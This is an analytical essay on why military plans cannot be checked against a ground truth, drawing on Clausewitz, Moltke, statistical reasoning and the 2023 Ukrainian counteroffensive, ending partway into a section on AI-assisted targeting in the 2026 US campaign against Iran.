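# Why there is no ground truth for the quality of a military plan

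## What it would take to know that a plan was good

A military plan is a written scheme that assigns forces, tasks, times and places to reach a military aim. Staff officers write plans, commanders choose among them, and afterwards historians, inspectors and the officers themselves judge them good or bad. The evidence needed to settle these judgements is almost never available, because units rarely carry out a plan as written, luck and the enemy strongly affect the outcome, and nobody sees how another plan would have gone. Planning therefore lacks a *ground truth*, meaning an independently established right answer against which to check a judgement.

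For a long time this problem troubled mainly historians and the people who run military exercises. It now matters to anyone who builds or buys AI systems for staff work, because people already ask language models to do some of the planning, as *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) points out. Anyone who claims that a model plans well has to say by what standard. Evaluators have tried simulated battles, the time a plan stays in force, officers' grades, feasibility checks and expert checklists. Each is a *proxy standard*, something measurable that evaluators use in place of the plan's quality, which they cannot observe.

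### From mission to order

Planning starts with direction from a higher headquarters. Halpin (1996) outlines a typical case in *The Army Command and Control Evaluation System (ACCES)*, which describes the US Army Research Institute's method for measuring how well a headquarters staff does its job in training. The case is a five-day exercise for a division, a formation of roughly ten thousand soldiers or more. The corps above it, which commands several divisions, is preparing to counter-attack to the east and orders the division to protect the corps's northern flank for seven days.

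That order sets an aim but not a method. The division could prepare a line of defence and wait. Halpin's commander prefers to move north fast, meet the enemy while both sides are still on the march, then occupy strong points and counter-attack from them when the chance comes. Each of these is a *course of action* (COA), a possible way to carry out a mission. A staff works out several COAs, and the commander chooses among them.

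Commanders seldom think up such options alone. Under US joint doctrine, the shared rules for operations that involve more than one service, the staff first does *mission analysis*, which defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues list its products, which include the tasks that higher orders specify or imply, the limits on what the force may do, the facts the staff can rely on, the assumptions it must make to keep planning, the information the commander still needs, the risks, and the mission restated in a single sentence. The staff then drafts several courses of action, plays each one through against the enemy's likely replies, compares them, and recommends one to the commander, who decides.

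At that point the commander has a concept, perhaps a paragraph and a sketch on a map. The staff turns it into an operation order. According to Halpin, the order's four major elements are the mission, the task organization (which units serve under which headquarters), the boundaries between units, and the schedule. Annexes cover artillery, supply, communications and the like. When the commander issues the order, units act on it. Later changes go out as *fragmentary orders*, short documents that amend only part of the original.

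### Tasks that come with an answer

Many kinds of difficult work can be checked in a way that everyone accepts. A game of chess ends in a win, a loss or a draw under fixed rules. One win does not prove that any particular move was right, but a player can set up the same position again and play on from it a thousand times. A programmer who repairs a fault can rerun the tests that failed before. The tests may miss something, but everyone who runs them gets the same result within minutes, and they work just as well on a rival's repair.

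Most tests of AI agents use tasks whose results an outsider can verify, such as resolving a software issue or navigating a website. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues observe that operational planning has no such outcome. It also has no model answer, because two staffs can describe the same mission in different words and with different emphasis, and both can do sound work. A third staff can hand in a fluent, coherent document that omits the one consideration on which the operation depends. Comparing that document with a reference text would not expose the omission, because the document contains no false sentence.

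### What "good" means

The *merit* of a plan is how likely it was to reach its aim with acceptable losses, given what the planners could know. Because merit is a probability, a good plan can fail and a poor one can succeed. Leaving later discoveries out of the judgement guards against outcome bias, the habit of rating a decision by how it turned out. What the planners could know includes information they had but neglected, such as a reconnaissance report they left unread.

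The phrase "at acceptable cost" is a problem because no instrument measures what is acceptable. By the fifth day of Halpin's exercise, the division has used up roughly 70% of its resources, counting those that the corps added along the way. It is still defending its sector and will apparently accomplish the mission. Halpin says that neither ACCES nor any other known method could determine whether that was worth the people and equipment. A corps commander who needed the division again the following week would presumably judge this differently from one who did not.

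Even the aim against which a plan is judged can vary. Halpin notes that a commander in an exercise may choose a course of action that looks tactically weaker than a conservative one because it will confront the staff with unfamiliar problems. That plan may be better for training people even though it is worse for winning.

Even if everyone agreed on the aim and on what they would sacrifice for it, the quality of a plan would still be hard to infer from the result of the operation, for three reasons. Units execute a different plan from the one the staff wrote, chance and a reacting opponent help produce the result, and only one plan is ever tried.

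### The plan on paper and the plan in the field

The familiar saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy loosely paraphrases Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian General Staff. In his 1871 essay *On Strategy*, Moltke wrote that a plan of operations cannot reach "with any certainty" past the first clash with the enemy's main force. His reason was that victory or defeat in a battle changes the situation so much that no one, however astute, can see beyond it.

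The original is a claim about foresight. It allows that a commander can plan the movements before the first battle, and it does not imply that planning is a waste of time. The first clash rules out some of what the commander intended, but it also creates opportunities that nobody expected.

Halpin's exercise shows how quickly the executed plan comes to differ from the written one. Soon after the start, a fragmentary order adds detail on when the 1st Brigade is to secure river crossings and help the other two brigades through. Over the next three days, another order adjusts the schedule because the division has succeeded earlier than expected. Others shift resources, redraw boundaries for a hasty defence, regroup units and change the mission to "withdraw and reconstitute". By the third day the corps can no longer support the aggressive posture, so it moves the division's rear boundary back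 to give the division more depth to defend against a series of fresh attacks.

If the flank holds, the original order deserves only part of the credit. Half a dozen amendments made in response to events also contributed, as did a decision at corps that the division's planners did not make. A good plan leaves room for such changes, so the staff's freedom to adapt is part of its merit. But this makes the reviewer's job harder, because a plan that left room for improvisation can leave a very similar record to a weak plan that was rescued by it.

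### Chance and an enemy who reacts

Some forty years before Moltke's essay, the Prussian general and theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" in *On War* for the difference between an operation as people imagine it and the operation as it happens. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," he wrote. His first example is a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a day's journey before night, four or five leagues on a good road with post-horses. At the next-to-last station he finds no horses, or bad ones. He then meets hills, poor roads and darkness, and is glad to arrive at all. Each mishap is ordinary, but nobody could have listed them in advance.

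Such mishaps multiply in an army because it consists of individuals. Clausewitz argues that a battalion remains a number of men, even if on paper its commander moves it as one piece by giving an order. Even the least important of these men can happen to cause a delay, and danger and exhaustion make this worse. Fog also hides the enemy, keeps a battery from firing at the right moment and stops a report from reaching the general. Rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one, so that a battalion arrives late, and it bogs down the cavalry.

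Because of friction, the same plan can lead to different results on different days. If the fog had lifted an hour earlier, the verdict on the general might have been the opposite. Friction therefore limits what anyone can infer about a plan from a single result. Clausewitz still judged commanders after the event, and he developed a method of critical analysis for doing so. He also warned generals not to expect a precision in results that friction makes impossible.

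Unlike the weather, an enemy can react to a plan. An opponent who notices an attack will move reserves to meet it, and may have guessed it beforehand. A plan's chance of success therefore depends on the opponent's habits and knowledge, which planners have to estimate from incomplete intelligence. Repeating the plan would not solve this, because an opponent who has met a manoeuvre once will be readier for it the second time. Chess players also face an opponent who reacts, but both players can see the whole board and start again from the same position.

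### The plan nobody tried

Statisticians have a notation for the remaining obstacle, that of *potential outcomes*. Take a single operation $i$: this force, this enemy, this ground, this week. Let $Y_i(A)$ equal 1 if the force would reach its aim at acceptable cost under plan A, and 0 if it would not. Let $Y_i(B)$ be the same for plan B. The effect of choosing A over B in this operation is

$$\tau_i = Y_i(A) - Y_i(B).$$

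$\tau_i$ is 1 if A would succeed where B would fail, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 if the choice makes no difference. If the commander picks A, we observe $Y_i(A)$ but can never observe $Y_i(B)$, the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened had a different plan been carried out in the same situation. After a success with A, $\tau_i$ is either 0 or 1, and we cannot tell which from the record of the operation. The general may have won because of the plan, or may have faced an enemy whom any plan would have beaten. After a failure, $\tau_i$ is either 0 or −1, and again we cannot tell which.

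Merit is harder still to get at than $\tau_i$. In the same notation it is

$$m_i(A) = \Pr\left(Y_i(A) = 1 \mid I_i\right),$$

where $I_i$ stands for everything the planners could have known. A single operation yields a one or a zero, and merit is a number somewhere between them. The notation also exposes the trouble with amended plans, because $Y_i(A)$ makes sense only if "plan A" names one definite thing. In the division exercise it names an order and a string of later changes, some of which depended on how the first days went.

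Halpin makes the same argument without symbols. He asks how anyone could determine what "would have or could have or should have occurred" under a different concept. He concedes that analytical wargames may give some clues, provided the alternatives start from identical positions. But a training scenario, like the real world, is too complex to repeat often enough and in enough detail.

Doctors face a similar gap, since no patient can both take a drug and not take it. They get round it by randomly assigning many patients to receive the drug or go without, then comparing the average results of the two groups. Comparing the success rates of different kinds of plan across many past military operations lacks this random assignment, because commanders fit plans to situations. A difference in success rates may therefore reflect the situations rather than the plans.

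Suppose that bold plans succeed 75% of the time against weak enemies and 30% against strong ones, while cautious plans succeed 80% and 40% of the time. Caution is better in both cases. Suppose also that commanders use 90% of their bold plans against weak enemies and 90% of their cautious plans against strong ones. The historical record will then show bold plans succeeding about 70% of the time and cautious ones 44%. A historian who trusted those totals would recommend bold plans, the worse choice against either kind of enemy. Sorting the operations by enemy strength would correct this error, but only if the historian knew that strength mattered and could measure it as the commander saw it at the time.

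### How many executions it would take

Some arithmetic shows how little a single result is worth even under generous conditions. Let plan A succeed 60% of the time and plan B 45%. That is a large difference by any practical standard, and a commander who knew of it would not hesitate. An observer knows both percentages but does not know which type of plan a staff has used, and begins with even odds. The operation succeeds. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the plan was of type A is now

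$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.60}{0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.45} \approx 0.57.$$

The success has raised the observer's confidence from 50% to 57%, and a failure would have lowered it to 42%. If the staff could use the same type of plan repeatedly in fresh but equivalent situations, the observer would need eleven successes in a row to be more than 95% confident, and even plan A would produce such a run less than once in two hundred attempts.

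Even if a reviewer could see how an operation would have gone under a different plan, chance could still hide which plan was better. Suppose A is the better plan, and the reviewer watches the same operation once under A and once under B, with luck falling independently each time. In 33% of cases A succeeds and B fails. In 18% B succeeds and A fails, so the worse plan looks like the right choice. In the other 49% both succeed or both fail, and the reviewer learns nothing about which is better.

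What would do is repetition of both plans. The usual design has two requirements. If the plans are in truth equally good, the test should announce a difference no more than 5% of the time; if they differ by the amount in question, it should detect this 80% of the time (its *power*). The number of executions needed for each plan is then approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}\right)^2}{(p_A - p_B)^2},$$

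where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two success rates and $\bar{p}$ is their average. With 0.60 and 0.45 the formula gives about 173 executions of plan A and another 173 of plan B. The number depends steeply on the gap. If plan B succeeded 55% of the time, each plan would need more than 1,500 executions. If plan A were a near certainty at 90% and plan B stayed at 45%, about 16 apiece would be enough, so results are not worthless when the difference is enormous. Competent staffs choosing between two serious options are unlikely to be in that position.

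All of these figures assume conditions that no war offers. Each execution would have to follow the plan as written, begin from the same situation, and meet an enemy who had learned nothing from earlier executions. Peacetime training does not come close to these conditions either. Halpin reports that ACCES observers collected data at seventeen division exercises and one corps exercise over several years. Even these exercises were not repeated trials of two fixed plans. A computer can run a simulated battle 346 times in an afternoon, but the analyst then knows only which plan does better in that simulation. More runs cannot establish whether the ranking carries over to a real battle.

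### The parts of a plan that have right answers

Some statements in a plan are still matters of fact that anyone with the data can check before the fighting starts. Planners can measure a route and calculate how much fuel a tank battalion will burn over it. If the battalion needs more than it carries, somebody has to plan a refuelling stop. They can also check whether a bridge will bear a given weight, and whether the plan puts two units on the same narrow road at the same hour, which is impossible. If two people check the same statement and disagree, they can find out which of them made the mistake.

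The same goes for much of the information that a plan rests on. In ACCES, Halpin's observers compared the reports that reached a headquarters with the actual state of the exercise. They calculated the percentage of correct entries for a unit's identity, capability and activity, and measured the error in its reported location in metres from "Ground Truth", its actual location. They could also check whether the issued order matched the commander's guidance. Halpin declined to score the commander's basic concept, the decision to go north fast instead of digging in.

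Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues make a similar distinction within mission analysis. Some of what a staff must establish is stated in a single document, some emerges only from reading several documents together, and some appears in no document and must be inferred. A checker can look up a stated fact, but can compare an inferred judgement only with what experienced planners think a competent staff would have concluded.

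Even the arithmetic in a plan holds only under assumptions. The staff officer who allotted three hours for the march of Clausewitz's battalion may have divided distance by speed correctly, but the estimate failed when it rained. *Feasibility*, whether a plan can be carried out with the time, fuel, forces and weapons available, can therefore be checked only relative to stated conditions. It is also more useful for rejecting plans than for recommending them. A plan whose vehicles would run out of fuel halfway is bad, which can be established without 173 executions, but a plan whose vehicles would all arrive is only worth considering further.

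Official doctrine builds this kind of screening into the choice of a course of action. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* presents JP 5-0, *Joint Planning*, as the keystone document for US joint planning, but notes that doctrine is official advice and the commander's judgement is paramount. Under this doctrine, a valid course of action meets five criteria. It is adequate if it can accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance, feasible if the force can do it with the time, space and resources available, and acceptable if the likely gain justifies the cost and risk. It is distinguishable if it differs in substance from the other options, and complete if it answers who, what, when, where, why and how. Feasibility and completeness can largely be checked. Distinguishability has no bearing on whether any of the options will work. Adequacy comes nearest to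 merit, but it is the staff's own yes-or-no judgement, made before the event, that the plan *can* succeed, and acceptability rests on a similar forecast of cost. None of the five criteria measures success, so a plan that works 60% of the time and one that works 45% of the time could both pass them all.

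## The Ukrainian counteroffensive of 2023

Few recent military plans are as well documented as the one for Ukraine's offensive in the summer of 2023. American, British and Ukrainian officers worked through it together for months. Reporters later interviewed dozens of the people involved, and researchers had access to data from the Ukrainian General Staff. The outcome is also clear, since the offensive reached none of its objectives. People who know the case well still disagree about whether the plan was good, which suggests that good records and a clear result are not enough to settle the question.

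### The plan and its forecasts

Ukraine aimed to drive south to the Sea of Azov and cut the corridor of occupied land between Russia and Crimea. Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds (2024) describe the planning in detail in *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. They wrote it in collaboration with the Ukrainian General Staff and warn readers that it is not impartial.

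By their account, the General Staff weighed five places to attack. The army would have had the most room to manoeuvre around Bakhmut, in the east, but nothing within reach there was likely to change the course of the war. Crossing the Dnipro river would have bypassed much of the Russian line, but Ukraine would have had to supply its force over a river under fire, the same problem that had defeated the Russians at Kherson. Many officers knew the ridge beside the Dnipro from their training, but an attack there meant two early river crossings, a narrow front, and fighting close to a nuclear power station. The other two options were routes south, one from Orikhiv through Tokmak to Melitopol and the other from Velyka Novosilka to Berdyansk. Russian defences were slightly denser on the Melitopol route, but the Berdyansk route was much longer, and the staff chose Melitopol.

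The original plan needed twelve brigades of a few thousand soldiers each. Three would pin down Russian forces in the east to stop them from moving south. Three armoured brigades would breach the defences along a 30 km front, and three mechanised brigades would pass through the gap and defeat the troops holding Tokmak. The last three would wait for the breakthrough and then drive on towards Melitopol. The attackers were to isolate Tokmak within seven days. The plan depended on speed because Russia could bring about 105,000 troops to this part of the front. At the planned pace, the attackers would meet only six regiments, roughly 30% of that force, before the rest could arrive.

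To develop the campaign plan, officers from the three countries held eight large tabletop war games, in which players work through a campaign on maps. *Miscalculations, divisions marked offensive planning by U.S., Ukraine* (The Washington Post, 2023) reported that the players found Ukrainian forces could, in the best case, reach the Sea of Azov in 60 to 90 days. It also reported that US military officials were confident that a frontal mechanised attack was feasible with the troops and weapons Ukraine had, but that US intelligence agencies put the chance of success at 50-50.

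Neither forecast is easy to refute. "60 to 90 days in the best case" describes how fast the operation could go if it went well, but gives no probability that it would. The intelligence estimate does give a probability, but a single failure is consistent with a 50% chance of success. An observer who was undecided between the agencies' 50% and an optimist's 75% should, after the failure, think the lower figure twice as likely as the higher one. Even that modest shift is justified only if the army carried out the plan that both forecasters had in mind.

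### Where the execution departed from the plan

The army did not carry out that plan, which began to change long before the attack started. According to Watling and colleagues, the main outlines of the offensive existed by September 2022. Ukraine's partners then took almost three months to agree on what equipment they could give. They pledged it in January 2023, and deliveries began to arrive by March. The Pentagon wanted Ukraine to attack in mid-April, before Russia could strengthen its lines further, but Ukrainian commanders said they were not ready without more weapons and training. The attack in the south began on 3 June, about seven weeks later than the Pentagon had wanted.

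Ukraine also divided its forces. American officers wanted to mass them at one point in the south, but Ukraine attacked on three axes, towards Melitopol, towards Berdyansk and around Bakhmut. A second Washington Post article, *In Ukraine, a war of incremental gains as counteroffensive stalls*, describes a roughly even split of the active brigades between General Oleksandr Syrsky in the north and east and General Oleksandr Tarnavsky in the south.

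Sources disagree about who decided on this split. *US and the West insisted on Ukraine's targeted counteroffensive to cut off* (Mazurenko, 2023), a summary of the Post's investigation, attributes it to the commander-in-chief, General Valery Zaluzhny, who insisted on operations along the entire front. The New York Times' *Key takeaways from United States’ secret military partnership with Ukraine*, published in March 2025, gives nearly the opposite account, in which the partners agreed on a strategy after war games in Wiesbaden and Zaluzhny embraced its central assault towards Melitopol. According to the Times, his subordinate and rival, Syrsky, wanted to attack at Bakhmut, and President Volodymyr Zelensky sided with Syrsky and divided the troops and ammunition. On this account, Ukrainian politics broke up an agreed plan. If Mazurenko's summary is right, the allies may never have agreed on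 a plan, and a reviewer would have to specify whose plan they were judging before assessing its quality.

The brigades that attacked were weaker than the concept required. Ukraine had kept its experienced troops on the front line over the winter and filled the new units mostly with recruits. The 47th Brigade was to lead the breach, and one of its senior commanders told the Post that about 70% of its soldiers had never been in battle. According to Watling and colleagues, such troops got five weeks of basic training in Britain and perhaps another month of training as units. They estimate that raising a force fit for offensive operations takes about eight months. Some brigades had up to five different kinds of armoured vehicle, often without manuals or spare parts. The 9th Corps, the group of brigades responsible for the initial break-in, had ten mine-clearing vehicles, most of a type that overheated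 and shut down after ploughing for a while.

Confusion between the attacking units and the troops already in the line delayed the first assaults until about three hours after the opening bombardment, so they began after dawn instead of at night. Engineers fired explosive lines to clear lanes through the minefields, but many lanes did not reach the far side. When a column entered a lane, Russian missiles or mines would stop the leading vehicle. The others had no room to turn, so those that tried to reverse or go around hit mines, and Russian artillery shelled the stranded vehicles.

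The 47th Brigade attacked on 7 June, aiming to advance nearly nine miles and reach the village of Robotyne in the first 24 hours. A Ukrainian defence official told the Post that Russian forces damaged or destroyed about 60% of the mine-clearing equipment within days. On the fourth day Zaluzhny paused the massed attacks and decided to have soldiers advance on foot in groups of about ten. This saved lives and vehicles but was much slower. Sappers cleared mines by hand at twilight, and infantry followed them, advancing one tree line at a time.

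As a result, the Ukrainians could not carry out the later stages of the plan as intended. Commanders committed the 10th Corps piecemeal, partly because the 9th had lost its specialist equipment. In July they sent in units from the reserve meant for the drive on Melitopol, and reduced the objective to Tokmak. The 47th Brigade claimed Robotyne on 28 August, nearly twelve weeks after it had expected to reach the village. After almost six months the Ukrainians had advanced about 12 miles, and they never took Tokmak.

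### What Russia did in the meantime

The plan was outlined when Russia was short of troops. By the time Ukraine attacked, Russian forces had roughly doubled. The figures below come from the Ukrainian General Staff. Watling and colleagues use them because the counting method stayed the same over time.

| Russian forces in Ukraine | Autumn 2022 | Early June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | about 200,000 | about 420,000 |
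| Tanks | about 930 | 1,980 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | more than 2,500 | 4,450 |
| Artillery pieces | 1,350 | 2,750 |
| Multiple rocket launchers | 660 | 860 |

Mobilisation produced the extra soldiers. Russia also withdrew across the Dnipro from Kherson, which secured its flank behind a wide river. From January it attacked along much of the eastern front with poorly trained troops and took enormous losses. Watling and colleagues think that the Russian command was accepting these losses to gain time to build its defences. The defences had three lines and were about 30 km deep in all. The 47th Brigade's commander found more than 20,000 mines marked on a captured map of one stretch, roughly four miles by four.

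Russian commanders also knew what was coming from leaked American documents, material from Ukrainian communications, and months of public talk about a spring offensive. Watling and colleagues conclude that some of them understood the wider plan better than the Ukrainian units carrying it out, because Ukraine had tried to keep it secret from its own side. They also say that Russian forces blew up the Kakhovka dam on the Dnipro in the first week of the offensive. The flood ended any threat of a Ukrainian crossing that might have held Russian troops in place. Later in the summer Russia rotated tired regiments out of the line, so the attackers kept meeting fresh ones.

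### A sound plan, badly executed

US officials blamed the execution, telling the Post that Ukraine had fallen short in basic tactics, for example by relying on drones to survey minefields when only soldiers on the ground could find buried mines. On 15 June, the Post reports, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked his Ukrainian counterpart, Oleksii Reznikov, why the army was not using its mine-clearing equipment for a larger assault or using smoke to hide its advance. Watling and colleagues also call the original concept "sound", but they criticise the plan the staff made from it. By June the planners knew they lacked the brigades for a fast breakthrough, and they hoped instead that the shock of the first attack would make the Russians break.

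To show that the concept was sound, someone would have to know what twelve properly trained and equipped brigades would have achieved at the planned speed, and no such force existed. Watling and colleagues say only that a breakthrough to Tokmak "was possible" with this concentration and tempo. Mines, missiles and helicopters slowed the attackers, and better brigades would have met them too, so assuming the planned tempo means assuming that the attack had already overcome most of the defence.

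The American criticism requires a smaller change to history, in which the same brigades attack with better tactics and most of them on one axis. The closest test came in October 2023, when Russia sent four brigades in armoured columns against a narrow strip of front at Avdiivka, with mine-clearing vehicles in the lead. As the Post points out, the Ukrainians had begun the same way, and the results were much the same. The Russians lost heavily and switched to attacks on foot. Concentration was evidently not enough at Avdiivka, but the troops, ground and defenders differed from those in the Ukrainian offensive. Russian forces also took the town the following February, so a reviewer writing in March might have drawn a different lesson from the attack than one writing in November.

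Watling and colleagues also leave open whether Ukraine should have concentrated its forces. They consider it an error to have divided them, because the other axes drew ammunition and specialist equipment away from the main one in the south. But they doubt that more troops or guns there would have helped much, because mines and Russian attack drones kept the artillery from moving forward and few companies could attack at once on that front.

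### A plan that could not have worked

Many Ukrainian officials thought their allies had asked for the impossible. Reznikov told Austin that Russian helicopters, drones and artillery destroyed armoured vehicles whenever Ukrainian troops tried to advance, and that without air support the troops had to dismount. Olha Stefanishyna, a deputy prime minister, complained that allies wanted brilliant advances from an army without fighter jets. The complaint was reasonable, because no NATO army would choose to attack such defences without air power.

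We cannot observe how the same offensive would have gone with an air force behind it. Watling and colleagues agree that the lack of air power was a serious disadvantage, but they argue that nobody could have built a Ukrainian air force able to support troops under Russian air defences in the time available. The lack of air power may therefore help explain the failure without having been an oversight by the planners. If the attack was hopeless without air support, the mistake was to attack at all. Proving that it was hopeless would require showing that no version of the ground plan could have worked, and the summer's fighting tested only one.

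In *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle attributes the outcome mainly to Russia's defences. He argues that deep, prepared defences have been very difficult to break through for more than a century, and that attackers have needed a defender whose positions were shallow, badly prepared or poorly supplied, or whose troops did not want to fight. Russian forces had such weaknesses at Kyiv, Kharkiv and Kherson in 2022, but not in the summer of 2023. In *Ukraine has a breakthrough problem*, written while the offensive was still under way, the political scientist Posen (2023) called breaking through prepared defences one of the most daunting military tasks.

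Biddle's argument has an advantage over the others, because it rests on many battles and anyone could have made it before June. It is evidence that the plan's chances were poor. But "very difficult" could mean a 10% chance of success or a 40% chance, and the historical cases do not show which applied to these brigades on this ground. Large attacks on prepared defences have also been rare. Watling and colleagues count only two in conventional wars between 1991 and 2023, the American-led attack on Iraqi forces in 1991 and Azerbaijan's offensive in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. Both succeeded, but against much weaker opponents. One of Biddle's conditions is whether the defenders want to fight. Ukraine's planners had bet that they would not, but nobody could observe this until the attack began.

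### A plan spoiled by late deliveries

Kyiv also complained about the supply of weapons. Euromaidan Press describes a blame-shifting game in which American officers pointed to the dispersal of forces over three fronts and Ukrainian officials pointed to scarce and late deliveries. Some equipment did arrive late. In August the United States was still sending mine-clearing vehicles, which Ukrainian crews were not ready to use until October, when the offensive was over. Longer-range missiles that could hit Russian helicopters on their airfields also arrived in October. According to Watling and colleagues, players in the war games had identified both minefields and Russian aviation as serious problems.

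Whether earlier deliveries would have changed the result depends on how Ukraine would have used the time. If it had attacked in April, as the Pentagon wished, it would have met thinner defences, but with brigades that had trained even less. Most of the Russian build-up was probably over by then, since the force had reached about 420,000 by May. If the partners had decided in September 2022, and if Watling and colleagues are right that a proper offensive force takes about eight months to raise, the brigades would have been ready in May 2023. Ukraine would then have attacked with much better troops, but at about the same date and against much the same defences. So a quicker decision would have improved the brigades or brought the attack forward, but could hardly have done both in full.

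Russia would also have responded to larger or earlier deliveries. Its commanders followed the deliveries closely and might have mobilised faster, laid more mines or attacked first. Outsiders also disagree about whether the deliveries were slow. National Review's *The Myth That Ukraine Was Slow-Rolled By Biden* treats Biddle's essay as proof that the United States made extraordinary efforts to supply the offensive in time.

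### Clausewitz's critical analysis

In *On War* (Book II, chapter 5), Clausewitz divided the study of a past campaign into three tasks. The reviewer establishes what happened, traces effects back to their causes, and then tests the means the commander used. Only the last task involves praise and blame, and it requires comparing those means with others the commander could have chosen.

The facts of the 2023 offensive are fairly secure, apart from gaps such as who divided the forces. Witnesses or documents also support several steps in the causal chain. Ukrainian vehicles piled up in the minefields because the lanes were narrow and the leading vehicle blocked them. The lanes were narrow because the brigades had few mine ploughs, as their partners had supplied fewer than doctrine requires. The mines were dense because the Russians had had months to lay them and knew where the attack would come.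 But this evidence does not show that the shortage of mine-clearing vehicles caused the whole offensive to fail. With thirty such vehicles instead of ten, the 9th Corps might have broken through, or the Russians might have destroyed all thirty.

Clausewitz expected such gaps. He wrote that effects in war seldom have a single cause, and that participants often conceal or forget their motives. He told the reviewer to follow the chain of causes as far as the evidence goes and then suspend judgement. In his view, the worst errors come from stretching a known fact to explain everything, and every verdict on 2023 is open to that criticism when it is presented as the whole explanation.

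Ukraine's planners appear to have made a mistake of this kind before the offensive began. Watling and colleagues think that the planners attributed the Russian collapse around Kharkiv in September 2022 to low morale, and that the real cause was a shortage of Russian troops there. A violent first attack in 2023 might have produced another collapse if morale had been the cause, but Russia had already made up the shortage of troops through mobilisation.

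Testing the means is harder. One of Clausewitz's examples is Napoleon's campaign in France in February 1814. Napoleon had beaten the Prussian general Blücher several times in a few days, then turned away to strike another allied army under Schwarzenberg, and won there too. Critics admired the manoeuvre, but Clausewitz asked what would have happened if Napoleon had kept after Blücher. He was convinced that the allies would have retreated to the Rhine instead of marching on Paris. His reasons included that Blücher was the more dangerous opponent and that changing direction wastes time. He did not expect every reader to agree, but he insisted that critics consider the alternative once somebody had named it.

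A reviewer can make this comparison for 2023 because the General Staff named its own alternatives. On the evidence that Watling and colleagues provide, the staff had good reasons, given what it knew, for choosing Melitopol from the five possible axes. The preparations were weaker, because players in the war games had warned of minefields and helicopters, yet the army attacked with few means of dealing with the mines and none of countering the helicopters. That was a fault whatever the result, although the planners shared it with the governments that controlled the equipment. A reviewer can reach both findings without knowing what would have happened under another plan, so neither shows that another plan would have succeeded.

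Clausewitz also asked reviewers to put themselves in the commander's position and disregard what he could not have known, especially the result. He admitted that nobody can do this completely. He discussed Napoleon's advance on Moscow in 1812, which rested on the belief that Tsar Alexander would make peace once Moscow fell. Napoleon's opponents had made peace after defeats in 1805, 1807 and 1809, but the tsar did not in 1812. Clausewitz accepted that people will judge such a bet partly by its result, because no calculation could have told Napoleon beforehand how the tsar would respond.

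Like Napoleon's bet, Ukraine's bet on Russian morale relied on the enemy behaving as he had before. Watling and colleagues call this a poor assumption and say it is unclear what the planners based it on, but they also report signs in its favour. Russian morale had looked low during the winter offensive, some Russian units feared NATO equipment in the first weeks, and in one action later that summer 15 Ukrainians drove 88 Russians from a position. If the Russian line had given way in June, staff colleges would probably now teach the same assumption as an example of good judgement about an enemy.

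### Betts's challenge

In *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, the American political scientist Richard Betts (2000) asked whether judgements of this kind are possible. He used "strategy" to mean a scheme for making military means produce political ends, which is broader than an operational plan, but two of the objections he examined apply directly to operational plans too. The first is that outcome bias distorts judgements made afterwards, while at the moment of choice almost any strategy has a plausible rationale that nobody can prove false. The second is that accidents and the enemy's actions leave leaders too little control over causes to get the effects they want.

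The argument between the allies closely fits the objection about rationales. Before June 2023, both had good reasons for their positions. The Americans wanted Ukraine to concentrate its forces because a single strong blow stood the best chance of breaking a deep defence. The Ukrainians disagreed because moving troops out of the east might have let the Russians advance there and perhaps towards Kharkiv. Both allies kept their opinions after the offensive failed. American officers said that Ukraine had not concentrated its forces enough, while most senior Ukrainian officers, according to the Post, still believed that more troops at one point would not have forced a breakthrough.

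Betts took the objections seriously and agreed that strategy is difficult and often fails, but he rejected the conclusion some draw, that sensible strategy is impossible. He also argued that leaders cannot do without strategy, because force used without any idea of how it will achieve its purpose is just killing. He thought the objections should make leaders cautious. They should prefer simple strategies, in which fewer things can go wrong, and think as much about limiting their aims as about finding more means.

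Simplicity matters because each additional thing that has to go right makes a plan less likely to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that the original concept needed five things: equipment on time, competent crews, a degree of surprise, open lanes through the mines, and a slow Russian response. If each had an independent 80% chance, all five would happen only 33% of the time, so the plan would probably fail even if the staff found every assumption reasonable.

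This is useful advice for the next planner, but it doesn't establish which of the 2023 plans was better. A single thrust towards Melitopol was simpler than an attack on three axes, but it depended entirely on one seven-day breakthrough, while the Ukrainian scheme offered some protection against a Russian attack elsewhere. Commanders did limit their aim to Tokmak in July, but by then they had used up much of the force that might have taken it. A reviewer can go further with Clausewitz's method and identify specific faults that a competent staff could have seen in advance, such as the neglect of warnings about mines, but can't determine how much those faults mattered. To say that a better-prepared attack would have reached the sea, the reviewer still has to estimate how Russian troops would have fought against it.

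## AI-assisted planning in the 2026 war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began striking Iran. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, ran the US campaign, Operation Epic Fury. The campaign hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, by the Pentagon's count. CENTCOM's staff worked with AI software that included a language model, and people soon cited the campaign as proof either that such software works or that it is dangerous. A reviewer grading the AI faces all the difficulties of the Ukrainian case and must also separate the software's work from that of the officers who used it.

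### What the AI did

Officials confirmed early that they were using AI but gave few details. In a video on 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, said that AI tools sifted data and cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, while humans made every final decision to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) notes that he did not name any system. Cooper's spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, gave slightly more detail in Manson's *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (2026), saying that AI did the initial screening of incoming data and analysts did the verification, but he declined to name the tools.

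By May, officials were naming the main AI system, the Maven Smart System. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference that the operation had "leveraged" Maven to strike its 13,000 targets, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them.

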